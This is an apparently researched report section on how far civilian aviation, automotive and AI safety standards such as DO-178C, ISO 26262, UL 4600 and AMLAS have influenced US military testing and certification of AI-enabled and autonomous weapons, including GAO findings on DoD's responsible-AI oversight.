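Code analysis made good sense in 2012, when DoD issued this edition. But a neural network's code is fairly short and ordinary, and its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training. An engineer could read every line of the code and still not know whether the system will detect the Marine.

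MIL-STD-882E also sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. Under DoD's acquisition rules, the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk, the executive who oversees a group of programmes can accept a serious one, and the programme manager can accept anything lower. Whether a programme proceeds therefore depends, in effect, on an official's approval, whereas outsiders can at least read in Waymo's published criteria what the company intends to check before it deploys.

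DoD appears not to have issued a successor to 882E yet. The directive's reference list cites the "current edition" of the DoD dictionary but cites 882E by letter and date, so a new edition of the standard would not apply until the directive was amended.

### What the guidebooks borrow

DoD's guidebooks are more likely to contain civilian material, because their writers could use anything they found useful. Two of the guidebooks, both from the office for developmental testing, cover AI and autonomy.

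The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) begins by acknowledging that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image can take 2<sup>100</sup> forms, or about a million trillion trillion, and images from real cameras can take far more. With conventional software, testers can often treat similar inputs as one case. But a trained model may respond very differently to two inputs that look the same to a person, so passing a test on one is weaker evidence that it will pass on the other.

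The guidebook recommends that testers join a project while engineers are still training the model, help write testable requirements, and use formal methods, which prove properties of a system mathematically. It treats older, rule-based AI as "just software" that needs no special approach.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. It covers machines that act physically in the world and says it is "not a directive". For assurance cases, it advises developers to write down "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false, and answer each one, as well as giving the basic claim, argument and evidence. For the launcher, a defeater might be that mud covers the rear sensor. The guidebook also says that a full assurance case takes a lot of time and money, and that it is hard to judge how much confidence the finished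 argument deserves.

Operational testers have firmer instructions in DoD Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, since a manual binds them and a guidebook doesn't. The civilian sources in the two guidebooks include these:

| Civilian source | Guidebook | What DoD uses it for | Level of spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's machine-learning glossary | Autonomous systems | Definitions of precision, recall, training data and others | Term |
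| IBM and DeepAI web pages | Autonomous systems | Definitions of reasoning, pattern recognition and others | Term |
| Glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board | Autonomous systems | Reference for testing vocabulary | Term, at most |
| White House budget office memo on AI, March 2024 | AI-enabled systems | Support for leaving out rule-based AI | Term |
| IEEE 1872.1-2024, on describing robots' tasks | Autonomous systems | An entry in the reference list | Term or method, at most |
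| AMLAS, a University of York process for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe | Autonomous systems | Recommended way to build assurance cases | Method |
| Safety case templates from Adelard, a British consultancy | Autonomous systems | Example diagram of an assurance case | Method |
| AdvoCATE, software from NASA | Autonomous systems | Tool for managing assurance cases | Method |
| *STPA Handbook*, from MIT | Autonomous systems | Hazard analysis | Method |
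| Failures of self-driving cars | AI-enabled systems | Worked illustration of hazard analysis for AI | Method |

Nothing in these sources reaches the third or fourth level, because the guidebooks are only advisory and none of the sources gives a figure that a weapon must meet. A programme office could still write AMLAS or an ISO standard into its own contract, but the guidebooks would not show this.

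At least seven terms in the autonomous systems glossary use wording from a Google web page, which Google can change at any time. Many other borrowed definitions come from a 2019 report by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that then included executives from Google and Microsoft. The borrowing shows some civilian influence, but no standards body agreed on these definitions.

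IEEE 1872.1 is the only numbered civilian standard in the Department of Defense guidebook's reference list. The list includes nothing from ISO, SAE, RTCA or UL, so an engineer from the car or aircraft industry would not find the standards that govern ordinary work in those industries. This is partly due to the guidebook's scope, which offers tools and resources from "trusted Federal sources", favouring NASA over SAE, and excludes commercial systems that aren't meant for military use. Cost may also have mattered, since ISO and SAE charge for most of their standards, whereas most of the documents on the list have a web link. The guidebook takes its methods from universities, NASA and the military's own laboratories.

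### STPA, a method with several homes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is probably the most substantial of these borrowings. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it because accidents often happen when every component works as designed. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands they send and the feedback they receive. People count as controllers.
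3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or keep it up too long.
4. Find out how each of those situations could arise.

In a hypothetical case, a Marine can send a "hold" command to a driverless launcher. A late hold is unsafe if someone is standing in the road. In the fourth step of STPA, analysts might find that the radio waits for a clear channel before it sends anything, and that enemy jamming can stretch the wait to eight seconds. The radio and launcher both work to specification, so a list of broken parts would miss the problem. STPA reveals it before the launcher is driven and gives the testers a specific trial to run.

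The US military and the car industry both learned STPA from MIT, though a reader who finds the method in both places could easily conclude that DoD took it from the car industry. The guidebook cites the MIT handbook directly, and also lists work that applies STPA to an aircraft controlled by a neural network. One of the method's early uses, in the mid-2000s, was on the US missile defence system, long before SAE published its recommended practice for using STPA on cars.

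### Do programmes follow the rules?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837, October 2026) examines how some AI projects handle DoD's guidance on "responsible AI", DoD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on ethical principles from 2020 and six tenets from a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of work.

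GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD in the summer of 2025, including all five armed services within it and the Special Operations Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the results included:

- Four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
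- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.
- Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use.

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states the first result more strongly, reporting that four officials said none of their requirements matched the tenets. It adds that the other seven expected continuous monitoring and that the remaining four had identified no operational risks. The lack of identified risks could be reassuring, or it could be alarming if those four teams had not looked hard for them.

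GAO's survey of ten cases is too small to support a general claim. GAO warned that the ten don't represent other AI projects. CDAO officials counted 378 projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. Some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps towards all six tenets, and nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

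It's also hard to say that anyone broke a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. The rules for weapons are stricter. Directive 3000.09 requires their AI to be monitored and to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 plan. But some of the ten projects are tools that aren't weapons, so the three officials who were unsure about monitoring may not have been required to do it.

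Some of the trouble came from suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the report, cites an Air Force response that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An office using such a model can test what it does but must rely on the vendor's account of how it was built. The Marine Corps complained that DoD's responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems.

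### The people who would write the standards

The directive leaves test standards to DoD's own offices, so the staffing of those offices matters. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. Hegseth argued that many of the office's functions were redundant or not required by law, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

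*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the CDAO's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, one of which was for an AI ethicist, by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had moved the CDAO down a level, from reporting to the Deputy Secretary to reporting to the research and engineering chief. Of the 64 lines of work from 2022, 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

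The council through which DoD's components were supposed to share information did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. DoD accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, but NPR found that DoD had carried out neither by 22 October 2026.

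A test office with half its staff can write fewer standards and check fewer test plans, which gives programme managers even more reason to rely on the supplier's own work. For a driverless truck, that work may include a safety case with many references to ISO standards. Civilian standards are therefore more likely to influence DoD testing without a decision to adopt them, although none of this brings them into DoD by itself.

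### The case for speed

The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of 9 January lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fielding AI quickly, alongside contracting, hiring and permission to run software on military networks. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

A serious argument for this is that commercial models now improve so quickly that a year of testing may produce results for a model its maker has already withdrawn. An enemy who changes tactics every few weeks can also make a thoroughly tested system useless before it reaches the front. Soldiers can die for want of equipment that is still in testing, and those deaths don't appear in test reports. Hegseth still proposes to gather evidence. He wants units to try AI in the field, report back within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". For a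 tool that drafts supply plans, a month of use by thousands of people may well reveal more than a formal trial would.

The argument is much weaker for a system that identifies targets. Units learn from experience only when they notice their mistakes, and a crew that has fired on a decoy or a farm truck may never find out. The strategy's main measures for deciding future funding, usage and mission impact, wouldn't help much here, since people can use a tool heavily because it's quick and sounds confident.

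Directive 3000.09 already requires some of the speed that Hegseth wants. Testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly, and officials in the second review must verify that the engineers can do so fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A new enemy decoy is a good reason both to retrain a model within a week and to have a one-day test that includes pictures of the decoy.

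DoD already has a 30-day deadline for new commercial models, but its February 2025 guidebook left the emerging problems of testing generative AI to a later edition. The CDAO's toolkit fills some of that gap. The strategy also requires the CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with it, so the guidebooks may change before they are complete.

The strategy's monthly waiver board may matter more than any guidebook. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the directive's testing section, which the Deputy Secretary's emergency waiver does not cover. Waiving it would be drastic for a weapon that chooses its own targets, and there is no public record of anyone doing so. The Deputy Secretary who signed the directive in 2023 is unlikely to have planned for such a board.

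Congress can put a requirement outside the board's authority by writing it into law. A Senate panel had approved its own provisions by July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026 is another attempt at legislation. Both are bills, so neither binds DoD.

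## Has civil aviation software certification become a military requirement?

Many military aircraft fly on software that companies wrote to DO-178C, an RTCA document that is the main guidance on software for civil aircraft. Directive 3000.09 lists no RTCA documents among its references. No general US rule requires the armed forces to follow DO-178C, but buyers have written it into contracts for particular aircraft or asked for a civil certificate that depends on it. Nearly all of this software is conventional. The civilian standard for machine learning in aircraft is still a draft, and it excludes most of what an air force might want an AI pilot to do.

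### From the severity of a failure to a software level

RTCA published DO-178C, the latest in a series that began in 1982, in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that software is safe to fly. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* allows companies that built their processes around the 1992 edition, DO-178B, to keep using those processes for new software if they meet certain criteria.

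Engineers first work out what a failure would do to the aircraft. This step happens outside DO-178C. It sorts failures into five categories, which Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* matches to five software levels. The level then sets how many objectives the developer must meet:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
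|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

(The count for level C varies: Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study from about 2013, puts it at 63.)

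An objective is something the developer has to show, such as that the code matches its detailed requirements. Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work. At levels A and B, a second person must compare the code with its requirements, while at level C the programmer may do it alone.

No level corresponds to a failure rate. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistics engineers use for physical parts don't work for software. A bolt can snap at random, but a software fault is present from the start and appears whenever an input triggers it.

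RTCA gave few reasons for its objectives, so Holloway tried to reconstruct the argument behind them. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that if other engineers have put the right safety requirements into the specification, software that correctly meets it won't make the aircraft unsafe. Holloway provisionally judged that, of the 71 objectives at level A, 21 bore directly on whether the software was correct, 36 gave reasons to trust that conclusion, and 14 set the context.

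When Holloway wrote, nobody had attributed a fatal airliner accident to a software error. Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software met its specification, but the specification was wrong, so improving the code alone would not have fixed the problem.

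### Four tests for three conditions

Under DO-178C, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and test every requirement. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, they may have missed a test or a requirement, or a programmer may have added code that no requirement calls for.

The level determines how thorough the measurement must be. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision, such as an "if", come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

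Suppose an aircraft allows reverse thrust if its left wheels are on the ground (A) and its right wheels are on the ground (B), or if a mechanic has turned on a maintenance switch (C). The decision is "(A and B) or C". There are eight possible combinations, and four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
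| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but give different answers, so A affects the answer by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. Verifysoft's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* calls each of these pairs of tests an independence pair.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the specification had "and". Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would satisfy the level B rule, but the faulty code would pass both. Test 2 catches the mistake because the faulty code would allow reverse thrust with the left wheels still in the air.

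MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions in the decision. LDRA's *DO-178C structural coverage analysis* gives the example of a decision with six conditions, where seven tests can be enough, compared with 64 to test every combination.

### Who decides whether a military aircraft may fly

US law classes the armed forces' aircraft as public aircraft, which need no FAA airworthiness certificate. The airworthiness authority of the service that flies them makes the final decision on whether they are airworthy. It starts from the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516C) and defines a certification basis, which is the list of criteria that a particular aircraft must meet. The handbook is only guidance, but the programme must satisfy the certification basis.

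The criteria let an authority accept DO-178C records or other evidence about software. Those in an earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2008), are qualitative, and engineers must look in the services' specification guides and in civil regulations for detail. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) has a similar arrangement, in which it prescribes its own design requirements for aviation software and identifies common approaches that meet them.

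In practice, militaries often seem to choose DO-178C. According to Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178 continues to adapt to emerging digital technologies*, armed forces have no duty to use civil certification guidelines but do so because it makes aircraft safer. LDRA's *The adoption of DO-178C in military applications* gives a more commercial explanation: military manufacturers often rely on suppliers who also work for the civil market and already know DO-178C, so they build on it in supplier contracts. LDRA sells testing tools for DO-178C, and the trade article quotes people in the industry, so neither is an ideal guide to how often this happens.

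The services also accept evidence that has little to do with DO-178C. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *A Decisive Shift*, a drone-autopilot maker says DoD staff increasingly observe or run flight trials of autonomous aircraft themselves, including trials with jamming. General Atomics flies its autonomy software at least once a month on aircraft such as the uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger jet. In 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. That pace would be very hard to keep up if each change had to meet DO-178C's 71 objectives.

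A military service could not easily adopt the civil limit on risk either. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, put the limit for catastrophic faults in civil avionics at around one in a billion, which engineers normally count per flight hour. Over 8,000 hours, a plausible life for a fighter, the risk would be eight in a million. Under MIL-STD-882E, whose sample figures cover an item's whole life, that would be a serious risk, so a fighter could meet the civil limit and still need an official to accept the risk. An official could also accept a fighter whose risk was far above the civil limit.

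### What four programmes required

Military aircraft derived from airliners provide the strongest evidence that civil certification can bind a military supplier. The US Air Force's KC-46A tanker is a modified Boeing 767, and the Air Force required Boeing to get it certified by the FAA. The FAA certified the altered airliner in December 2017 and the aircraft with its military equipment in September 2018. Boeing had a fixed-price contract, so it bore the cost of delays. It has lost more than $7 billion on the tanker, for many reasons besides certification.

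The KC-46A contract required civil certification, but the FAA's approval didn't settle whether the aircraft was a good tanker. The Air Force set its own threshold for accepting the aircraft and chose to be lenient. In January 2019 it accepted the first one despite known faults in the cameras that crews use to guide the refuelling boom, and kept the right to withhold up to $28 million per aircraft until Boeing fixed such problems.

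European governments wanted civil certification for the Airbus A400M, a transport plane designed for the military from the start. Its engine-control software helped delay the first flight to December 2009, largely because the developers had not documented it to the standard that civil certifiers expected. EASA certified the aircraft in 2013. Two years later, an A400M crashed near Seville, killing four of the crew, after someone accidentally erased the calibration data for three of its engines while installing software. The engine computers still had their code, but they could not interpret the engine readings without that data.

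The British defence ministry asked for more than the civil evidence when it bought the C-130J transport. Lockheed Martin had developed the important software to DO-178B, but the ministry commissioned a separate analysis of the code. The analysts found errors that the civil process had missed. They also reported no clear difference in quality between level A and level B code, which casts doubt on the idea that the extra objectives for level A make software better.

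Civil airspace gives militaries another reason to care about certification, since their aircraft have to share it with airliners. In the United States, a service that wants to fly a drone there needs the FAA's authorisation, but it vouches for the drone's airworthiness itself. Germany found the problem much more expensive. In May 2013 it cancelled the Euro Hawk surveillance drone, on which it had already spent more than €500 million, because officials expected to pay another €500 million to €600 million to certify it for regular flights in European airspace. Germany's military certifies its own aircraft, so no civilian regulator had imposed this cost. (NATO countries have since agreed on shared airworthiness requirements for drones.)

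### Why full coverage says little about a neural network

The Seville crash is a useful warning about AI, because a neural network also depends far more on stored numbers than on code. The computer multiplies the input by these numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. Processing a single photograph can run every line of the code, and a few more photographs will usually make every decision in the code come out both true and false.

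An engineer could therefore reach full MC/DC in an afternoon and learn almost nothing about whether the network works. If someone replaced the trained weights with random ones, coverage would still be 100%, but the network could no longer tell a runway from a field.

Tracing also fails for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee writing the new standard, contrasts machine learning with ordinary software, where people write a design that others can read and can trace the code back to what the aircraft needs. In machine learning, the training process produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it back in that way because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight.

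Some researchers have tried to measure coverage of the network's neurons instead of its code. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed four criteria modelled on MC/DC. Roughly, they treat the neurons in one layer as conditions and a neuron in the next layer as the decision, then look for pairs of tests in which changing a condition by itself changes the decision. The team included Rob Ashmore of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility of Neural Network Coverage Measures*, later concluded that the existing measures could not give as much confidence as coverage does for traditional software. They saw other uses for the measures, such as choosing between two networks that perform equally well or detecting unusual activity while a network is running.

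This is fairly good evidence that civil aviation's testing methods have influenced defence work. MC/DC is a specific criterion that came from civil aviation, and defence researchers started from it when they considered how to test neural networks. But they were doing research, and they concluded that the method didn't work well enough.

Militaries that buy the latest commercial models face another difficulty with certification, because they do not control how those models are trained. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software that lets commercial language models fly small drones. Its developers ran 937 unit tests, 116 integration tests and 29 adversarial cases, as well as simulated missions and flights in netted cages. They acknowledge that certification would also need a formal safety assessment, tests traced to requirements, independent checks and trials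 outside a cage. They also point out that EASA's process for machine learning assumes that the developer controls the training, which nobody can do with another company's language model.

### A civilian standard for machine learning, still in draft

SAE and EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill the gap. Its standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

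The draft keeps DO-178C for ordinary software and adds a process for the part that contains the trained model. Engineers call the process W-shaped because it joins two V-shaped ones. In the first V, they specify, train and validate the model. In the second, they install it on the aircraft's own hardware and verify it there, because a model that ran on a large computer may behave differently once compressed to fit a small chip.

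As of August 2025, the draft had limits that would exclude a lot of military AI:

| Limit | Military use it would exclude |
|---|---|
| Level C or lower | Any function whose failure could directly kill people, such as flying a jet close to another |
| Supervised learning only | AI pilots that learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning |
| No learning after deployment | Software that adapts to an enemy during a mission |
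| No coverage of information security | Attacks on the model or its data |

The committee plans to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in a second issue. EUROCAE expects a report by mid-2027 on what that would require. For now, a contract could not sensibly require an AI fighter pilot to comply with ARP6983, because the standard would not apply to it.

Even where the standard applies, it doesn't specify how well a model must perform. The committee treats safety in machine learning largely as a matter of meeting performance thresholds, but engineers set those thresholds in the requirements for the whole system. For example, they might require a model that warns pilots about other aircraft to detect 99% of them at three kilometres. An air force could adopt the entire process but require 90% instead.

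The draft also treats a trained model as finished software that is either qualified or not. This approach suits airliners, which change slowly, but it fits much less well with Hegseth's wish for updates that outpace the enemy, because each retrained model would have to go through at least part of the process again.

Defence contractors already have influence over the standard's text. The committee's two chairs come from Airbus, which builds the A400M, and Thales, which sells radars and missiles. EUROCAE lists nobody from a defence ministry or an armed service among the committee's leaders. Airbus and Thales also have large civil businesses, so their presence doesn't show that anyone is drafting the standard with weapons in mind. But through this work both companies will know the process well, and they may offer it to defence customers without being asked.

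### What EASA is adding

EASA is further along than most regulators with rules for AI. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on computer hardware for aircraft AI, predicts that EASA will recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, so a company that follows the standard would satisfy the rules.

EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. At level 0 it only gathers and analyses information. At level 1 it assists someone, and at level 2 it takes decisions or actions while a person oversees it. At level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. (These numbers are unrelated to DO-178C's letters.)

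In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI, which cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A draft guidance paper from June 2026 extends EASA's approach to level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning.

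EASA has applied its earlier guidance papers to certification projects without waiting for the new rules. It did this through special conditions, which are one-off requirements for designs that the existing rules didn't foresee.

None of this binds an air force, because EU law leaves military aircraft to national authorities, and the EU's AI Act, which prompted EASA's proposal, exempts AI systems built solely for military use. EASA's work could still affect a military, as it did with the A400M, if a government asks for a civil certificate for an aircraft that contains AI.

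### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Runtime assurance allows engineers to use a neural network in an aircraft without proving that the network is safe. The network flies the aircraft while a much simpler program monitors it and takes over if the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. Engineers can check the simpler program thoroughly by conventional methods, without having to understand how the network works internally.

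ASTM, an American standards body, published a standard for runtime assurance, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers uncrewed aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. Hobbs and Li, writing at the Air Force Research Laboratory, describe the two editions as the first certification recommendations for this approach. They consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until someone can prove more about neural networks.

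Their main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. Here the complex controller is the human pilot, who sometimes blacks out under high acceleration or loses track of where the ground is. Auto GCAS tracks the aircraft's position relative to the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

The rule can be checked with simple geometry. In an invented case, an F-16 dives at 30 degrees at 200 metres a second. Rolling the wings level takes one second, in which the aircraft loses 100 metres of height. It loses roughly another 140 metres in the pull-up. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the system has to act by the time the aircraft is about 290 metres above the ground. The calculation is the same whether a person or a neural network put the aircraft into the dive.

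The harder problem was to keep Auto GCAS from annoying pilots. One pilot told researchers that a single mistake would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", and the system acts only after a pilot would normally have reacted. By 2023 Auto GCAS, which contains no machine learning, had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s.

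Runtime assurance works well here because the system can measure the danger using a terrain map and the aircraft's position. No comparably simple rule would let a monitor detect that a neural network has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, so the technique is much more useful for flying an armed drone than for choosing its targets.

The military is unlikely to have learned runtime assurance from F3269, because Auto GCAS entered the F-16 fleet in autumn 2014, after more than three decades of research, and ASTM published the standard three years later. ASTM may not have taken the idea from the F-16 either. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at the DoD-funded Software Engineering Institute had worked out a general design in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one. Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example, because it could fall back on control laws from the older 747.

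Military and civil engineers had therefore both used the idea well before anyone standardised it. ASTM added an agreed way to present it to a certifier, and military work has since adopted some of that. Hobbs and Li list F3269 next to MIL-HDBK-516C and MIL-STD-882E among the documents that aerospace system designers should consult where appropriate.

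## Which self-driving car test methods have reached military vehicles?

In May 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD office that brings in commercial technology, offered $30 million in prizes for driverless cars to move people and supplies around military bases. The call for proposals, *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)*, uses the levels of automation from a civilian standard, SAE J3016. DIU also tells companies to follow other civilian safety standards but doesn't name any. No public US military purchase of driving software has come much closer to requiring such standards, and this one covers ordinary cars on ordinary roads. Programmes for vehicles that may encounter an enemy have adopted software, vocabulary and some test methods from the car industry, but there is no public evidence that they have adopted a pass mark.

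### Seven standards and one collision

Suppose a driverless truck hits a pedestrian at dusk. Seven civilian documents deal with different parts of the explanation of the crash. Two concern the truck's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is designed to work.

| Standard | Edition | Subject | Question about the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | April 2021 | Levels of driving automation | Was a person supposed to be watching the road? |
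| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | Did the brake controller fail? |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm when nothing has broken | Did a working camera system take a dark coat for a shadow? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | AI components | Did the training images include enough people at dusk? |
| ISO 34503 | First, 2023 | Describing the operational design domain | Did the design allow for driving at dusk? |
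| ISO 34502 | First, 2022 | Choosing test scenarios | Should testers have tried this one? |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | The safety case | Why did the company think the truck was safe enough? |

J3016 has six levels, from 0 to 5. At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. At level 4 the system does all the driving within its operational design domain and brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. The manufacturer assigns the level, and because J3016 is a classification, it contains no test that a level 4 vehicle must pass.

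ISO 26262 is more numerical. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in the relevant situation (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). In effect, they add up the ratings. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

In a hypothetical truck, the main brakes might fail in everyday traffic, with a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. If a driver could usually still stop the truck with the parking brake, the third rating is 2 and the hazard is at level C. Without a driver, the third rating rises to 3 and the same brakes must meet level D. The target at that level is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. This target covers faults such as a burnt-out chip, but not a neural network misreading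 a scene.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They redesign the system to address known hazards, and use simulation and road trials to search for unknown ones. Each company must set its own acceptance criteria because the standard gives no general figure.

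UL 4600 lists what a safety case has to consider and requires an independent assessment of that case, but it likewise has no pass mark. Its third edition added material on trucks.

ISO 34502 is the closest thing to a benchmark for driving. Testers ask which collisions are foreseeable and whether a competent, careful human driver could have prevented them. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover most army bases or any dirt tracks. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, uses a similar imaginary driver, who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and can brake at up to 0.774g. If a military test plan used those figures, they would clearly have come from the regulation.

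Car standards covered AI components last. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in how they handled data and changes over a system's life. ISO/PAS 8800, published a month later, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained models. It is a provisional document that ISO must turn into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

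Few laws require any of this. UN Regulation 157, which applies in Europe and Japan among other places, requires the people who audit a manufacturer to be competent in ISO 26262 and the first version of ISO 21448, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to conform to either. California uses J3016's levels to define which vehicles its autonomous driving rules cover. No US federal law makes any of the seven compulsory. Existing federal vehicle safety standards also exempt vehicles built to military specifications and sold directly to the armed forces, so even if Congress added standards for driving software, they might not apply to a Marine Corps launcher.

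### How AMLAS builds its argument

ISO and UL tell a company to justify its AI components, but an engineer still has to work out what the justification should look like. The best-known recipe is AMLAS, from the University of York, which the DoD guidebook on autonomous systems recommends. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Many of their examples concern a vehicle that has to detect pedestrians:

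1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and decide which of them depend on the learned component. For example, it must identify people on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. If another sensor also watches the crossing, the component's share of the burden may be lighter.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure in a model. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian might have to be no more than 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. The model might also need an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose.
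3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and collect three separate sets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification. They also look for gaps. With 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and most datasets will lack some.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, test them on the second dataset, pick one and record why.
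5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, concentrating on difficult conditions. They may also prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the vehicle and check that it still meets the requirements with real sensors and real hardware.

Every stage also produces part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 items of evidence from the whole process, which it applies to an emergency braking system alongside the process in ISO 21448.

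The secrecy in the fifth stage matters because developers who know that the model missed a cyclist in fog can add that image to the training data so that the model passes on it. The model may still miss the next cyclist in fog. DoD's test manual has a similar rule, but this is weak evidence of borrowing, since nearly everyone who trains models learns to hold back test data.

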